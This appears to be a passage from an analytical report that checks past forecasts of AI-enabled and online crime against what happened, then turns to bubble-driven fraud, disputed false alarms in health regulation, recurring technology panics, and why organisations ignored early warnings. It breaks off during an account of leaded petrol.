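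The other two forecasts are rankings from University College London. *AI-enabled future crime* (Caldwell, Andrews and colleagues, 2020) brought together 31 people from universities, companies and the public sector to compare 20 possible crimes. They ranked the crimes by the harm to victims, the profit to criminals, how achievable each crime was and how hard it would be to stop. The ranking covered about the next 15 years. Trozze and colleagues reviewed the literature on cryptocurrency fraud and asked a group of experts to rank such crimes.

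Foresight, ICSPA, and Brundage and colleagues all stated that their scenarios were not predictions. That is reasonable, since scenarios can help people prepare for several possible futures, but it also means that no event can show them to be wrong. The table applies a stricter test than the forecasters intended, treating each claim as due by the end of the period they chose. The verdicts are this report's own, not those of a published review.

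| Forecast | Claim | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight Crime Prevention Panel, to 2020 | Electronic crime will keep growing | By 2020 fraud, much of it online, was the most common crime in the Crime Survey for England and Wales | Hit |
| | Individuals will be able to commit much more far-reaching crimes | They did, though one student's "ILOVEYOU" virus had already infected millions of computers in May 2000 | Hit |
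| | Property crime may fall while violence rises | Both fell | Mixed |
| | Proof of identity will become one of the main ways to reduce crime | PINs and phone locks spread, but "main" has no measure | Unscorable |
| Foresight, to 2018 | Criminals will stay hidden and automate many small thefts | This was common within a few years | Hit |
| | Complex systems will become less trustworthy unless the market finds new safeguards | There is no agreed measure, and "unless" allows for the opposite result | Unscorable |
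| | Governments will curtail mass surveillance, or expand it | Different scenarios covered both possibilities | Unscorable |
| ICSPA, to 2020 | Attackers will disrupt power supplies | Hackers cut off about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in 2015 | Hit |
| | Botnets will move from people's devices to the cloud | The Mirai botnet of 2016 used hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and similar devices | Miss |
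| | Criminals will exploit augmented reality, which adds digital images to what people see | Too few people used it in daily life | Miss |
| | Malicious software will infect people's implants | No confirmed criminal attack had injured a patient this way | Miss |
| Brundage and colleagues, to February 2023 | Criminals will impersonate people with synthetic speech | A British energy firm lost €220,000 in 2019 to a caller whose voice, according to its insurer, AI had faked | Hit |
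| | People will fake videos of national leaders | In 2022 a fake President Zelensky told Ukrainian soldiers to surrender | Hit |
| | Small groups will attack with swarms of autonomous drones | No known case | Miss |
| | AI may eventually impersonate someone in a video chat | Fraudsters did this to Arup in 2024, but "eventually" sets no deadline | Mixed |
| Caldwell and colleagues, to about 2035 | Audio and video impersonation is the most worrying AI crime | Fraudsters have used both for large thefts | Hit |
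| | Driverless vehicles as weapons belong in the most worrying group | No well-known attack so far | Open |
| | Small burglar robots are a minor concern | No sign of them so far | Open |
| Trozze and colleagues, no end date | Ransomware is among the most profitable and feasible cryptocurrency crimes | Victims paid more than $1 billion in 2023, according to Chainalysis | Hit |
| | Ponzi schemes are neither very profitable nor very feasible | High-yield investment schemes took about $5 billion in 2024, according to Chainalysis | Miss |
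| | "Pump-and-dump" schemes, in which promoters talk up a token and then sell it, do the least harm | Nobody has measured harm across these crimes in a comparable way | Unscorable |

Of the 21 claims, eight were hits, five were misses, two had mixed results, four were too vague to score and two are still open. These claims are a selection from a much larger number, and a different selection would change the totals, so they don't give a success rate. The pattern of hits and misses is more informative.

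### Right about the crime, wrong about the date

All eight hits were about what kind of crime would occur. None of the 21 claims gives its own year or a number of victims, so the forecasters ran little risk of being wrong about timing or scale.

Most hits also extended something that was already happening. *Project 2020* acknowledges that the vast majority of its general categories of threat already existed to some degree in 2012. Criminals had stolen money online long before the panel predicted more electronic crime in 2000, and a company was already selling voice imitation when Brundage and colleagues wrote. Someone with no special knowledge could have matched many of these hits by predicting that criminals would commit existing crimes with newer tools.

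The forecasts that most clearly got the timing wrong were about crimes that depended on a new product spreading first. Criminals can't do much with augmented reality, for example, until many people use it. ICSPA deliberately assumed in its scenarios that people would adopt new products quickly, arguing that technology had outpaced expectations for half a century. That pattern doesn't reliably predict how fast any particular product will spread. Smartphones spread very quickly, but augmented reality glasses did not, and a forecaster who overestimated the market for the glasses would also have overestimated the crime involving them.

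Even the stories that gave dates were too optimistic about how quickly institutions would respond. *Project 2020* described a world in which countries had concluded a treaty in 2017 on the conduct of states in cyberspace and had set up an international court for cybercrime by 2020. In reality, neither existed by 2020.

Brundage and colleagues forecast phishing well because they reasoned from costs rather than from a particular invention. A personalized message is more likely to deceive its recipient than a generic one, but somebody has to research the victim and write it. They argued that AI would make this work cheaper, so criminals would no longer have to choose between sending many messages and sending convincing ones. They added that attackers might not need to speak the victim's language. In terms of crime opportunity theory, AI reduces *c*, the cost of an attempt, so more people become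 worth attacking.

This reasoning helped forecasters predict how AI would be misused, but they could not use it to predict when. Fraudsters fooled an Arup employee with a fake video meeting about a year after the five-year period had ended. Others expected AI crime much too soon. Brundage and colleagues cite a 2017 survey at Black Hat, a security conference, in which 62% of respondents thought attackers would use AI within 12 months. In February 2018, about halfway through that period, Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented case. Secret cases may have existed, which makes the forecast difficult to check.

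The scale of misuse was even harder to predict. One of Brundage and colleagues' scenarios describes "WannaLaugh", ransomware that uses AI to find weaknesses in phones and laptops. It infects hundreds of millions of devices, and tens of millions of people have to pay €300 each. If 20 million paid, the criminals would collect €6 billion. In reality, ransomware gangs increasingly demanded large sums from companies and public bodies instead of small sums from large numbers of people. Brundage and colleagues wrote the scenario as fiction, not as an estimate, but it shows that a forecast can be right about the type of crime and still be wrong about who pays and how much.

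Forecasters tend to judge their own work more favourably. Trend Micro (2021), a security company that took part in *Project 2020*, called it "a fairly accurate prediction" of the technology and risks of the day. SC Media's *Must see TV* credits the project with anticipating the trade in personal data and the gig economy, in which people live on short-term jobs. The credit is fair, since Kinuko sells her own data and earns her living from several part-time activities. But these successes concern work and business, not crime, so they should not count in favour of the forecasts about misuse.

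Precise forecasts are harder to make over long periods. Contributors to the Foresight review generally felt that even five years would have been too long for a forecast of online crime. The 2004 project covered almost three times that period, and most of its evidence was gathered by late 2003, just as hackers were starting to seek profit rather than fame. The contributors accepted that the project team could not reasonably have anticipated this change. That judgement, too, was made in hindsight, so it deserves some caution.

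One part of the 2004 project that aged well was a checklist in its summary, developed by Ekblom. It covers the offender's resources, the target, the surroundings, and the people or software that make a crime easier or harder. Five years later, a financial-sector official told reviewers that it was still relevant. The checklist makes no predictions about 2018 that could prove right or wrong, but people can apply it to products that nobody had imagined when Ekblom wrote it.

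### Missing ransomware

*Project 2020* warned about stolen data, hijacked computers, gang wars and attacks on robots. It did not mention ransomware, even though criminals in 2012 were already locking people's computers and demanding payment, often while posing as the police. Baines and Ferguson later prepared new scenarios for 2030 in *Scenarios for the Future of Cybersecurity*, and found ransomware in threat reports for 2020 from both international organisations and security companies. Their general list of criminal activities included two categories missing from the earlier list, extortion and influence operations.

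Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, made the same mistake six years later, in 2018, when they worked with the research organisation CNA on four scenarios for cybersecurity in 2025. In one, quantum computers spread to criminal networks. In another, AI detected intrusions and repaired weaknesses on a heavily monitored internet. Merrill and Weber (2025) reviewed the results in *Cybersecurity futures 2025* and listed ransomware among the things the project had missed, calling it "an ironic and unacceptable miss" because the knowledge had been available. The ransomware WannaCry had disrupted hospitals in England and computers around the world in May 2017.

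They explain that the group had concentrated on technology and paid too little attention to economic organisation and incentives. Ransomware became much more damaging when its developers started renting it to other criminals, who no longer needed the skill to write it themselves. This required no technical breakthrough. A forecaster who scanned scientific papers for new inventions would probably have missed it, but one who asked how extortionists got paid and who did the work might have found it.

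We pick out the early signs of ransomware knowing which ones mattered, so they are weak evidence that anyone could have foreseen its scale. There is better evidence that forecasters could at least have listed it as a possibility. Brundage and colleagues did so in the same year as the Berkeley group, and suggested that criminals might use AI to negotiate with victims.

Sexual deepfakes are another serious omission. Brundage and colleagues' scenarios of digital, physical and political attacks include faked speeches and a cleaning robot that kills a minister, but no sexual images of people who had not consented. Caldwell and colleagues' examples of their top-ranked crime were impersonating a child on a video call to elderly parents, gaining access to a secure system by phone and faking a public figure's behaviour. Yet when Deeptrace counted deepfake videos in 2019, almost all were pornographic.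 One possible reason for the omission is that both groups thought mainly about attackers who wanted money, political influence or physical destruction. Caldwell and colleagues used criminal profit as one of four ranking criteria, which would lower the rank of an abuse that people often commit for other reasons.

Expert panels can also misjudge a crime that they know well. The experts consulted by Trozze and colleagues considered Ponzi schemes neither very profitable nor very feasible, even though such schemes dominated the literature. Chainalysis later traced $9.9 billion to cryptocurrency scams in 2024 and attributed about half of it to high-yield investment schemes, several times what it recorded in ransomware payments that year. The comparison is inexact because high-yield schemes aren't always Ponzi schemes, and the experts may have been judging what a typical scheme earns rather than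 the combined total. But the SEC's simple warning to investors in 2013 was a better guide to total losses than the panel's ranking.

### Asking developers to foresee misuse

Forecasting panels usually study technology from outside. The people who build it know more about what it can do, but may also have more reason to emphasise its benefits. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, required every paper to discuss its possible effects on society, good and bad. The conference published about 1,900 papers that year, so the requirement tested researchers' foresight on a large scale.

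Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements and found that researchers discussed benefits more readily than harms. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, found that some statements described specific consequences while others were so general that they could apply to almost any AI research. A general statement may be honest, since someone who proves a theorem about how AI systems learn may have no idea who will use it. But writing one can also be a quick way to satisfy a conference rule. NeurIPS replaced the requirement with a checklist in 2021.

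Two of the statements are now old enough to compare with what happened. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, warned of misuse for misinformation, spam, phishing, fraudulent student essays and the invented stories swindlers use to gain a victim's trust. People later used language models for all of these. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020), which helped establish the method behind many of today's image generators, warned that people could fake images of prominent figures for political purposes, and that better models might make fakes harder to detect. Both happened, but the paper did not mention fake sexual images of private individuals.

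These examples suggest that developers can name important misuses when asked, though they miss some of the same things the forecasting panels missed. The examples are weak evidence about developers in general. Both papers were chosen in 2026, after they had become famous, so the selection relies on hindsight that a fair test should avoid. The GPT-3 team also included people who had thought about misuse for years, and several had worked on the staged release of GPT-2.

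Ordinary researchers seem to have less practice at anticipating misuse. *"That's important, but..."* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 20 computer scientists about the unintended consequences of their work. Most considered the subject important but rarely examined it systematically. They had no established procedure for doing so, and their careers rewarded publishing quickly. If these interviews are typical, many developers fail to identify a misuse because nobody has given them the time or a reason to look for one.

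Several teams have therefore built tools that suggest possible harms. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) starts with a description of a planned AI system and combines ways it might go wrong with the people it might affect. It turns each combination into a short unfinished story, which paid participants and a language model complete with a possible harm. This produced 4,113 harms for five planned systems. People and the model together produced a more varied list than either did alone. Nine professionals who work on responsible AI said the tool suggested harms they would not have thought of, but some worried about having to review so many.

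That worry is justified. A developer who receives a list of 800 possible harms for one product must, like the official with 200 warnings, decide which ones deserve money and attention. A longer list is less likely to omit a serious misuse, but it will usually also contain more false alarms.

Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) took a more selective approach with *Farsight*, a tool for people building applications with language models. It shows them news reports about related AI incidents and suggests possible uses, affected people and harms, which they can edit. In a study with 42 participants, people who had used Farsight became better at identifying harms on their own afterwards. This is more encouraging than a long list produced by software, because the participants seem to have learned something they could apply to another product. It isn't known how long the improvement lasts, or whether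 it would lead them to change a design.

The studies of AHA! and Farsight measured whether people produced more, or more convincing, descriptions of harm, but didn't check whether the harms later occurred. Ratings of plausibility can't replace that check, because people may overestimate or underestimate how likely a harm is. To run it on the NeurIPS statements, researchers could draw a random sample of the papers, extract every specific misuse that the authors named, and ask people who don't know which forecasts came true to judge how precise each one was. Other researchers could then search for evidence of each misuse, and for misuses of the same methods that no author had mentioned.

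## Studies that count many technologies or many alarms

Histories of technology seldom include uneventful cases, whereas a random sample of research papers would include some that nobody went on to misuse. Two teams have included uneventful cases in studies of stock market bubbles, which can create opportunities for fraud. Another team has checked a long list of alleged false alarms.

### Stock market bubbles

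Sorescu, Sorescu and colleagues (2018), in *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles*, examined 51 major innovations that companies introduced between 1825 and 2000. They defined a bubble as a rapid rise in the company's share price followed by a fall, and found one after 37 of the innovations (73%). INFORMS, the journal's publisher, said in its announcement, *A study of 175 years of stock market activity* (2018), that they identified bubbles with statistical tests, whereas earlier researchers had mostly judged price movements in hindsight.

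Bubbles were larger when an innovation was more radical, more visible to the public, and more able to create business for other products, as smartphones did for apps. Companies usually raised money by selling new shares during the bubble. On average, their shares still beat the market from the start of the bubble to its end, so investors who bought early and held on did well. People who bought near the peak could lose heavily, and a dishonest promoter would look for these buyers.

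Goldfarb and Kirsch (2019), in *Bubbles and Crashes*, studied technologies that had no bubble as well as those that did. They compare the problem to choosing a diet for racehorses, where knowing that champions ate a lot of oats doesn't help unless we also know what the losers ate. They identified what accompanied speculation in 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970, then tested their theory on 30 later technologies, making 88 in all. One of the original 58 was insulin, which they found had attracted no speculation despite its dramatic effect on children's health.

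They call any large rise and fall in prices a "boom and bust", and reserve "bubble" for cases in which inexperienced investors rushed in and popular stories about the technology encouraged them. Shares in the Radio Corporation of America rose from $43 in January 1926 to $568 in September 1929, then fell to $15 in 1932.

The telephone is a harder case. Goldfarb and Kirsch describe how shares in the National Bell Telephone Company with a face value of $100 sold for $50 in mid-1879, and how the last of them sold for $600 within months. Bell had just settled its dispute with Western Union, its most dangerous competitor, so investors had a good reason to pay more, even though the rise looks like a mania. Few investors were ordinary savers. Outside the 12 largest shareholders, the average investor held more than $1,100 of shares, about three years' pay for an American worker.

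The stricter definition would give a lower share of bubbles even if both teams had studied the same technologies, but the choice of technologies also affects the share. Sorescu and colleagues needed share prices, so they studied only innovations from publicly traded companies. Goldfarb and Kirsch note that many important technologies came from private firms, or from large firms with many other products, and they count these as cases in which no bubble could form.

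In an invented example, 60 of 100 technologies come from companies with traded shares. Prices rise and crash after 44 of those 60, and inexperienced investors play a large part in 30 of the crashes. Two teams could agree on all these events and still report different rates of bubbles. One could report 73% by counting all 44 crashes among the 60 technologies with traded shares, and the other could report 30% by counting only the crashes in which inexperienced investors played a large part, among all 100 technologies.

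William Goetzmann started from booms instead of technologies, studying 42 national stock markets from 1900 to 2014. When a market had at least doubled within three years, a crash wiped out the gains only 10% of the time, according to PBS's *With market bubbles, what goes up doesn't always come down*. A very fast rise in prices is therefore weak evidence that a crash is coming. This doesn't contradict the 73%, because a whole national market is steadier than one company's shares.

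Share prices can also rise and crash when investors act rationally. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) models a new technology whose productivity is still uncertain. While only a few companies use it, investors can limit their risk by owning many other shares. Once the whole economy starts to adopt it, they can no longer spread the risk, so they demand a higher return and prices fall. The rise and fall look like a bubble afterwards, but nobody could have predicted them. Pástor and Veronesi found support for the model in American share prices during the spread of the railways and the internet. If the model is right, some critics who predicted a crash were correct only by luck.

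### What makes a bubble more likely

Goldfarb and Kirsch identify four factors that raise the chance of a bubble, though none guarantees one.

| Factor | Why it matters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about who will profit | Investors can believe several different success stories at once | In the early 1920s nobody knew whether the money in radio would come from broadcasting, receivers or transmitting equipment |
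| "Pure-play" companies, which depend on the one technology | Investors need shares whose price follows the technology | Tesla is a purer bet on electric cars than General Motors |
| Stories that bring investors' beliefs into line | A dramatic event draws many people to the same market | After Charles Lindbergh flew the Atlantic in 1927, 127 aviation companies sold shares to the public |
| Inexperienced investors | They are more likely to trust a story they can't check | In the dot-com boom, customers of the online broker E*Trade were over seven times as likely as Merrill Lynch's to trade with borrowed money |

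Goldfarb and Kirsch define a bubble partly by its stories and inexperienced investors, so every bubble they find will have both. Their theory is more informative about booms and busts, which they can identify from prices alone. They also discuss technologies for which the theory predicted a bubble that never came, so events can at least contradict the theory.

They illustrate it with electric street lighting, because Cleveland and London bought the same system from its inventor, Charles Brush. In 1879 Brush lit a square in Cleveland with 12 lamps, and newspapers reported that the lamps had turned night into day. The city's wealthy businessmen financed Brush's company and most of its serious competitors. These investors knew one another and expected to keep their shares, which would have been hard to sell anyway because Cleveland had no stock exchange until 1900.

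In London almost anyone could buy shares. The stock exchange would list any company whose shares people wanted to trade, and buyers had up to two weeks to pay, so they could speculate with money they didn't have. In the first five months of 1882, British electrical companies registered with £9 million of authorised capital. In mid-May, shares in the British Brush company lost £600,000 of their value in three days. The comparison is useful because the two cities had the same technology but differed in how easily inexperienced people could buy shares, although two cities aren't enough to prove a theory.

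### From bubbles to fraud

A bubble creates opportunities for fraud, but investors can lose money in one without being defrauded. In February 2000 the online toyshop eToys was worth $7.7 billion, about a third more than Toys "R" Us, which sold as much in a day as eToys did in a year. eToys closed 13 months later. Its chief executive had said openly that the company was "losing money fast on purpose" to build its brand, and investors lost almost everything without anyone having to lie to them. A study of share prices would also miss some frauds, such as Theranos, which defrauded its investors but never traded on a stock exchange.

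Cleveland also had would-be swindlers. Goldfarb and Kirsch cite historians who found perhaps forty attempts by fly-by-night promoters to raise money for dubious lighting companies, but little sign that they raised much. Crime opportunity theory would explain this by a lack of suitable targets within their reach, since the rich investors backed people they knew. By the same reasoning, London should have suited swindlers better, but the crash there doesn't show that its promoters were dishonest.

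Wang, Winton and Yu (2010) tested the link more directly in *Corporate Fraud and Business Conditions*, a study of American companies selling shares to the public for the first time. Fraud was more common when investors were optimistic about a company's industry, but less common when their optimism was extreme. One possible reason is that a company doesn't need to lie when investors are already eager to buy. The study included only frauds that came to light, and it compared industries rather than technologies. It supports the idea that optimism helps swindlers, but neither it nor the 73% figure shows what share of new technologies lead to investment fraud.

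### The 88 alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner's review of dismissed alarms about health and the environment also covered 88 cases, by coincidence. They searched for cases using terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the cases came from a handful of books. They compared each alarm with the conclusions of international scientific bodies or, where no international review existed, with those of national agencies and individual studies.

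| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The jury is still out | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain, which damaged some high-altitude forests in the eastern United States |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power, where critics of regulation had left out radioactive waste |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon, which can form substances that cause cancer but also prevent botulism |
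| Regulatory false positive | 4 | Saccharin |

*Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) is an earlier report on the same four false positives. In 1977 the United States required a warning label on saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but scientists later concluded that it doesn't have this effect in people. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a disease called Southern corn leaf blight to ruin much of the crop. The blight returned but did far less damage than it had the year before. American regulators were also slow to allow irradiated food, although repeated reviews found it safe to eat.

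The remaining case, the most expensive, began in January 1976, when 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a flu virus similar to the one behind the 1918 pandemic. One of them died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials stopped the programme because of a possible link with a rare nerve disease, Guillain-Barré syndrome. By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases, including six deaths. The vaccinations and later compensation cost more than $180 million.

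Four in five Americans never had the swine flu vaccine, and the virus still didn't reappear anywhere in the world that winter, so the case doesn't raise the same doubt as the Y2K repairs. Hansen and Tickner don't think the decision to vaccinate was clearly wrong, because leading theories of the time predicted an epidemic. They are more critical of how officials reached it. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were more cases, but the advisory committee never properly discussed the idea.

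Critics of the review objected mainly to its verdicts. Cox argued that Hansen and colleagues had counted risks as real based on regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions or on statistical associations that might not be causal. Cox also objected that they had treated an assumption that children swallowed contaminated soil as evidence that dioxin was harming them. Cox wrote that even a nonexistent risk could count as real under these criteria, which might explain why they found so few false positives.

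The Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of environmental campaigners, complained in an article on Cambridge Network that "high confidence" meant whatever the reviewers decided it meant. It also pointed out that a fear could not count as a false positive until a regulator had acted on it. Both points are fair, although the article misreports how the reviewers classed the scare about the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine.

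Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently, and they published the full list so that people could try. They also offer two explanations for finding only four false positives. Some companies call every warning about their products a false alarm, so a list of alleged false alarms would include many real risks. Regulators may also demand so much evidence that they rarely act unnecessarily but miss real dangers, much as American forecasters issued fewer tornado warnings and missed more tornadoes. In that case, the low count would partly reflect regulators' reluctance to act.

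### Why 4 in 88 is not the false-alarm rate

The four false positives make up 4.5% of the 88 cases, but the same table supports much higher figures. Among only the cases with a clear verdict, 28 real risks and four false positives, the share is 12.5%. Counting the 11 alarms without regulation as false too raises it to 15 of 43, or 35%. That figure is too high, because one of the 11 was the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women. If all 32 undecided alarms also proved false, the total would be 47 of 88, or 53%.

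Some of the cases that were undecided in the 2013 review have since become clearer. For example, a 2024 review for the World Health Organization concluded that mobile phones probably don't cause brain cancer.

However they are counted, these 88 cases can't show how often warnings in general prove right, because the list includes only alarms that someone had publicly called needless. Warnings that nobody disputes any more had little chance of being included, which makes warnings look less reliable. The list also leaves out false alarms that people forgot without arguing about them, which makes warnings look more reliable. Nobody knows which of the two missing groups is larger.

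The list also provides very little evidence about misuse, because almost all of the cases concern pollution, food, medicines or accidents. The closest to misuse is Chemical Mace, a spray for incapacitating people.

The European Environment Agency's figures don't support its claim that false positives are "few and far between" compared with warnings that governments neglected. The agency chose the neglected warnings on the advice of its editors and an advisory board, but found the alleged false alarms by searching for them, so comparing the two totals doesn't show how often each mistake happens.

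### Orben's cycle of panics

Media historians are more likely to think that alarms are usually false. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) compares psychologists who study new technology to Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to push the same rock uphill forever. Orben, a psychologist, also worked on the large surveys of teenagers' wellbeing.

The cycle begins when a technology becomes popular, especially among children, and adults connect it with a problem that already worries them. Politicians take up the fear because standing up to a new industry wins them attention and is easier than reducing poverty or improving schools. They then turn to scientists, who have no shared theory from earlier technologies and so start again with the crudest question, whether the new one harms children in general. They ask later which children it affects and whether the content matters more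 than the device. Before they have an answer that legislators can use, a newer technology arrives and attention shifts to it.

Orben finds signs of this pattern over several centuries. In the 18th century people worried that novels caused "reading addiction" and immoral behaviour. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to crime stories on the radio and at the cinema, and she compared them to alcoholics. The number of radios in the United States had risen from 17 million to 44 million in the previous eight years.

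In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for delinquency. Legislators restricted comics, but young people's aggression remained a problem. A US government task force later named violence on television as a major cause of violent behaviour, although an earlier study had found that television didn't make children more aggressive. Critics have since made similar claims about video games, smartphones and social media. Sidonie Gruenberg, the director of the Child Study Association of America, had already noticed this pattern in 1935, when she wrote that radio was only the latest invention to frighten parents, after films, cars, the telephone and cheap paperbacks.

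Orben's history is good evidence that the same fears recur and that research tends to follow the same course. It doesn't show how often such fears are justified, because Orben chose examples of panics and so included no new medium that parents welcomed or ignored.

The end of a panic also doesn't prove that the fear was wrong. Orben writes that research didn't settle any of these worries, and that people moved on to the next technology. Parents today are relaxed about radio drama because they have stopped thinking about it, not because someone repeated Preston's study with better methods. Preston's evidence was weak, since anxious children may already have been more drawn to frightening stories. But weak evidence of harm doesn't show that a technology is safe, and the word "panic" can make the question sound settled.

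### Research that arrives too late

Five years later, Orben put more of the blame on companies. In a 2025 paper in *Science*, she and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University argued that research on digital technology is now too slow to hold its makers to account. According to the University of Cambridge's summary of their argument, companies release products to huge numbers of people and leave independent scientists, who have far less money and limited access to data, to look for harm. The scientists can't produce good evidence in time that a product causes harm, and governments hesitate to regulate without that evidence, so companies have little reason to pay for safety research. Products may also change every week, so a study can be out of date before it is finished.

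Orben and Matias propose that researchers begin testing remedies while they are still collecting evidence of harm, instead of waiting until they have proved it. A panel of experts, members of the public or affected communities would decide how much evidence was enough to start. Less evidence would be required for a company that obstructed independent research or hid its own safety tests, so secrecy would no longer delay action. The public could also report harms to official registers, as drivers already report car crashes.

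Testing remedies early could produce evidence as well as protect users. If researchers changed a feature for a random group of users and that group slept better than the rest, the researchers would learn something about both the remedy and the harm. Registers of reported harms are a weaker idea for this kind of problem. A car crash is easy to recognise, but a parent who reports that an app has made a child anxious may be wrong about the cause. Parents in 1941 could have filled a register with reports of radio addiction. Such reports can show researchers where to look, but their number would rise with public fear even if nothing else changed.

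### How both can be right

Hansen and Tickner think that fear of false alarms shouldn't prevent precautions. Orben calls the precautionary principle "very extreme" and worries that it could hold back useful technology. Their apparent disagreement about whether alarms are usually justified comes mostly from counting different things. Hansen and Tickner ask how often regulators acted without need, while Orben describes public fears, many of which led to research and speeches but few rules. Under Hansen and Tickner's definition, a fear that led to no regulation can't be a false positive, however baseless it was. Comic books might have qualified, because legislators did restrict them, but they weren't on the list.

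Chemicals and media also differ as subjects of study. Scientists can measure the level of a chemical in someone's blood and compare rates of disease. The effect of a medium on a child depends on what the child reads or watches, with whom, and what other activities it replaces. Researchers are therefore less likely to find a large and consistent effect, even if some children suffer badly.

An example with invented figures shows how both views could hold even for the same set of alarms. Of 100 public fears about new products, 20 are justified. Regulators act on ten and choose well, as nine of the ten are justified.

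| Invented example | Justified | Unfounded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators acted | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Regulators did nothing | 11 | 79 | 90 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

A historian of panics who said that 80% of the fears were unfounded and a student of regulation who said that only one rule in ten was needless would both be correct. The student of regulation could correctly add that regulators had ignored 11 real dangers for every needless rule.

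Neither figure shows what would happen if regulators became more willing to act. Suppose they lowered the standard of evidence, as Orben and Matias recommend for companies that obstruct research, and acted on 30 fears instead of ten. They might then deal with 18 of the 20 real dangers, but 12 of their 30 interventions would be needless, or 40% instead of 10%. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the interventions cost and how easily regulators can reverse them. A label on a sweetener is cheap and easy to remove, but nobody could take back a vaccine that 40 million people had already received.

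## How organisations responded to warnings

Studies of how officials and managers respond to a warning usually divide the response into stages. In *Warnings* (2017), the former White House security officials Clarke and Eddy write that an organisation must hear a forecast, believe it and then act on it. The management scholars Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins use similar stages, which Istari's *Predictable surprises* lists as recognising a threat, making it a priority and mobilising the resources to stop it.

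Bazerman and Watkins call some disasters "predictable surprises". MDWiki's *Predictable surprise* defines these as problems that at least some people know about, that are getting worse and that will probably become crises, but that the people in charge don't prioritise or don't respond to fast enough to prevent severe damage. Failing to notice a problem can be hard to separate from failing to act on it. Bazerman told Harvard Gazette's *Missed opportunities* (2014) that busy people who come across something puzzling often choose not to learn more, which falls somewhere between the two.

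### Six explanations

Some warnings reach people who have no power to act on them. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* uses the term "institutional ignorance" for cases where somebody in society has the relevant information but the decision-makers do not. Aela Callan's warning about Myanmar, for example, went to Facebook staff who worked on bullying.

People also treat a quiet start as proof of safety, as British officials did when they cited the lack of reported fraud as a reason to extend telegraph money orders. The agency describes a worse example from the BSE ("mad cow disease") epidemic. Vets identified the disease in 1986, and the British government reassured the public that there was no evidence of cows passing it to their calves. Researchers did not start looking for such evidence until 1989, and eventually found that cows could pass it on. In MIT News, Clarke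 describes a related problem called "first occurrence syndrome", in which people discount a disaster because it has never happened before.

In *Why did business not react with precaution to early warnings?*, Le Menestrel and Rode attribute companies' behaviour mainly to cost. In almost all the cases they reviewed, companies expected to make more money by carrying on, while other people would suffer most of the harm. Asbestos was cheap in Britain partly because its price left out costs that fell on families, the health service, insurers and building owners. Departments of one organisation can have the same conflict. In the Post Office, investigators wanted telegraph orders confirmed, but the Telegraph Branch stood to lose customers if they were.

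Businesses that expected to be harmed themselves behaved differently. Oyster farmers at Arcachon in France supported restrictions on TBT, a poison in boat paint, and French beekeepers fought for recognition of evidence against the insecticide Gaucho. These examples support the cost explanation better than more cases of companies in denial would, because they show businesses taking warnings seriously when their incentives were reversed. Le Menestrel and Rode think such cases are a minority.

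People who give warnings may also lack standing, or critics may call them alarmists, as researchers called OpenAI when it held back GPT-2. In the 1760s the physician George Baker traced outbreaks of colic in Devon to lead in the equipment that crushed apples for cider, the county's main export. Clergymen, mill owners and other physicians condemned him, according to Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. Even a respected expert has trouble if no one else has studied the problem yet, because, Clarke says, decision-makers typically ask which other experts agree.

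A warning can be too vague to act on, like the many forecasts in *Project 2020* that specified a crime but no date or scale. Clarke and Eddy distinguish strategic warning, which identifies an enemy's intent, from tactical warning, which gives the time, place and method of an attack. Clarke, the White House's counter-terrorism chief before September 2001, says he and others gave strategic warning about al-Qaeda but could not give tactical warning of the attacks.

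Finally, false alarms may reduce the attention people give to later warnings. Mazur (2010), in *True Warnings and False Alarms*, argues that regulators who act on a false warning lose credibility, which makes the next risk harder to handle. Critics of social media had to contend with the memory of earlier panics over radio, comics and television, although it is hard to show that anyone dismissed a particular warning because of those panics. Le Menestrel and Rode cite a different limit on attention, the "finite pool of worries". A person who is anxious about losing a job may have little concern left for an uncertain future hazard, whether or not earlier alarms were false.

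These explanations can reinforce one another. People tend to interpret ambiguous evidence in their own interest, often without realising it, so a manager who would lose money by acting on a warning may sincerely find it vague or its author unconvincing. A president of Manville, an American asbestos company, later said that the blunder that cost thousands of lives "was denial". Some companies also created doubt on purpose. The tobacco industry paid for new research institutions to study second-hand smoke to "keep the debate alive".

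### Leaded petrol, heeded fifty years late

In the early 1920s Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, found that adding tetraethyl lead to fuel stopped engines from "knocking", which happens when fuel ignites too early. In 1922 the chemist Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would stay in the air of busy streets. The Surgeon General, who headed the service, wrote to the chairman of General Motors within months. Midgley replied that the company had considered the question very seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken", and that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect.

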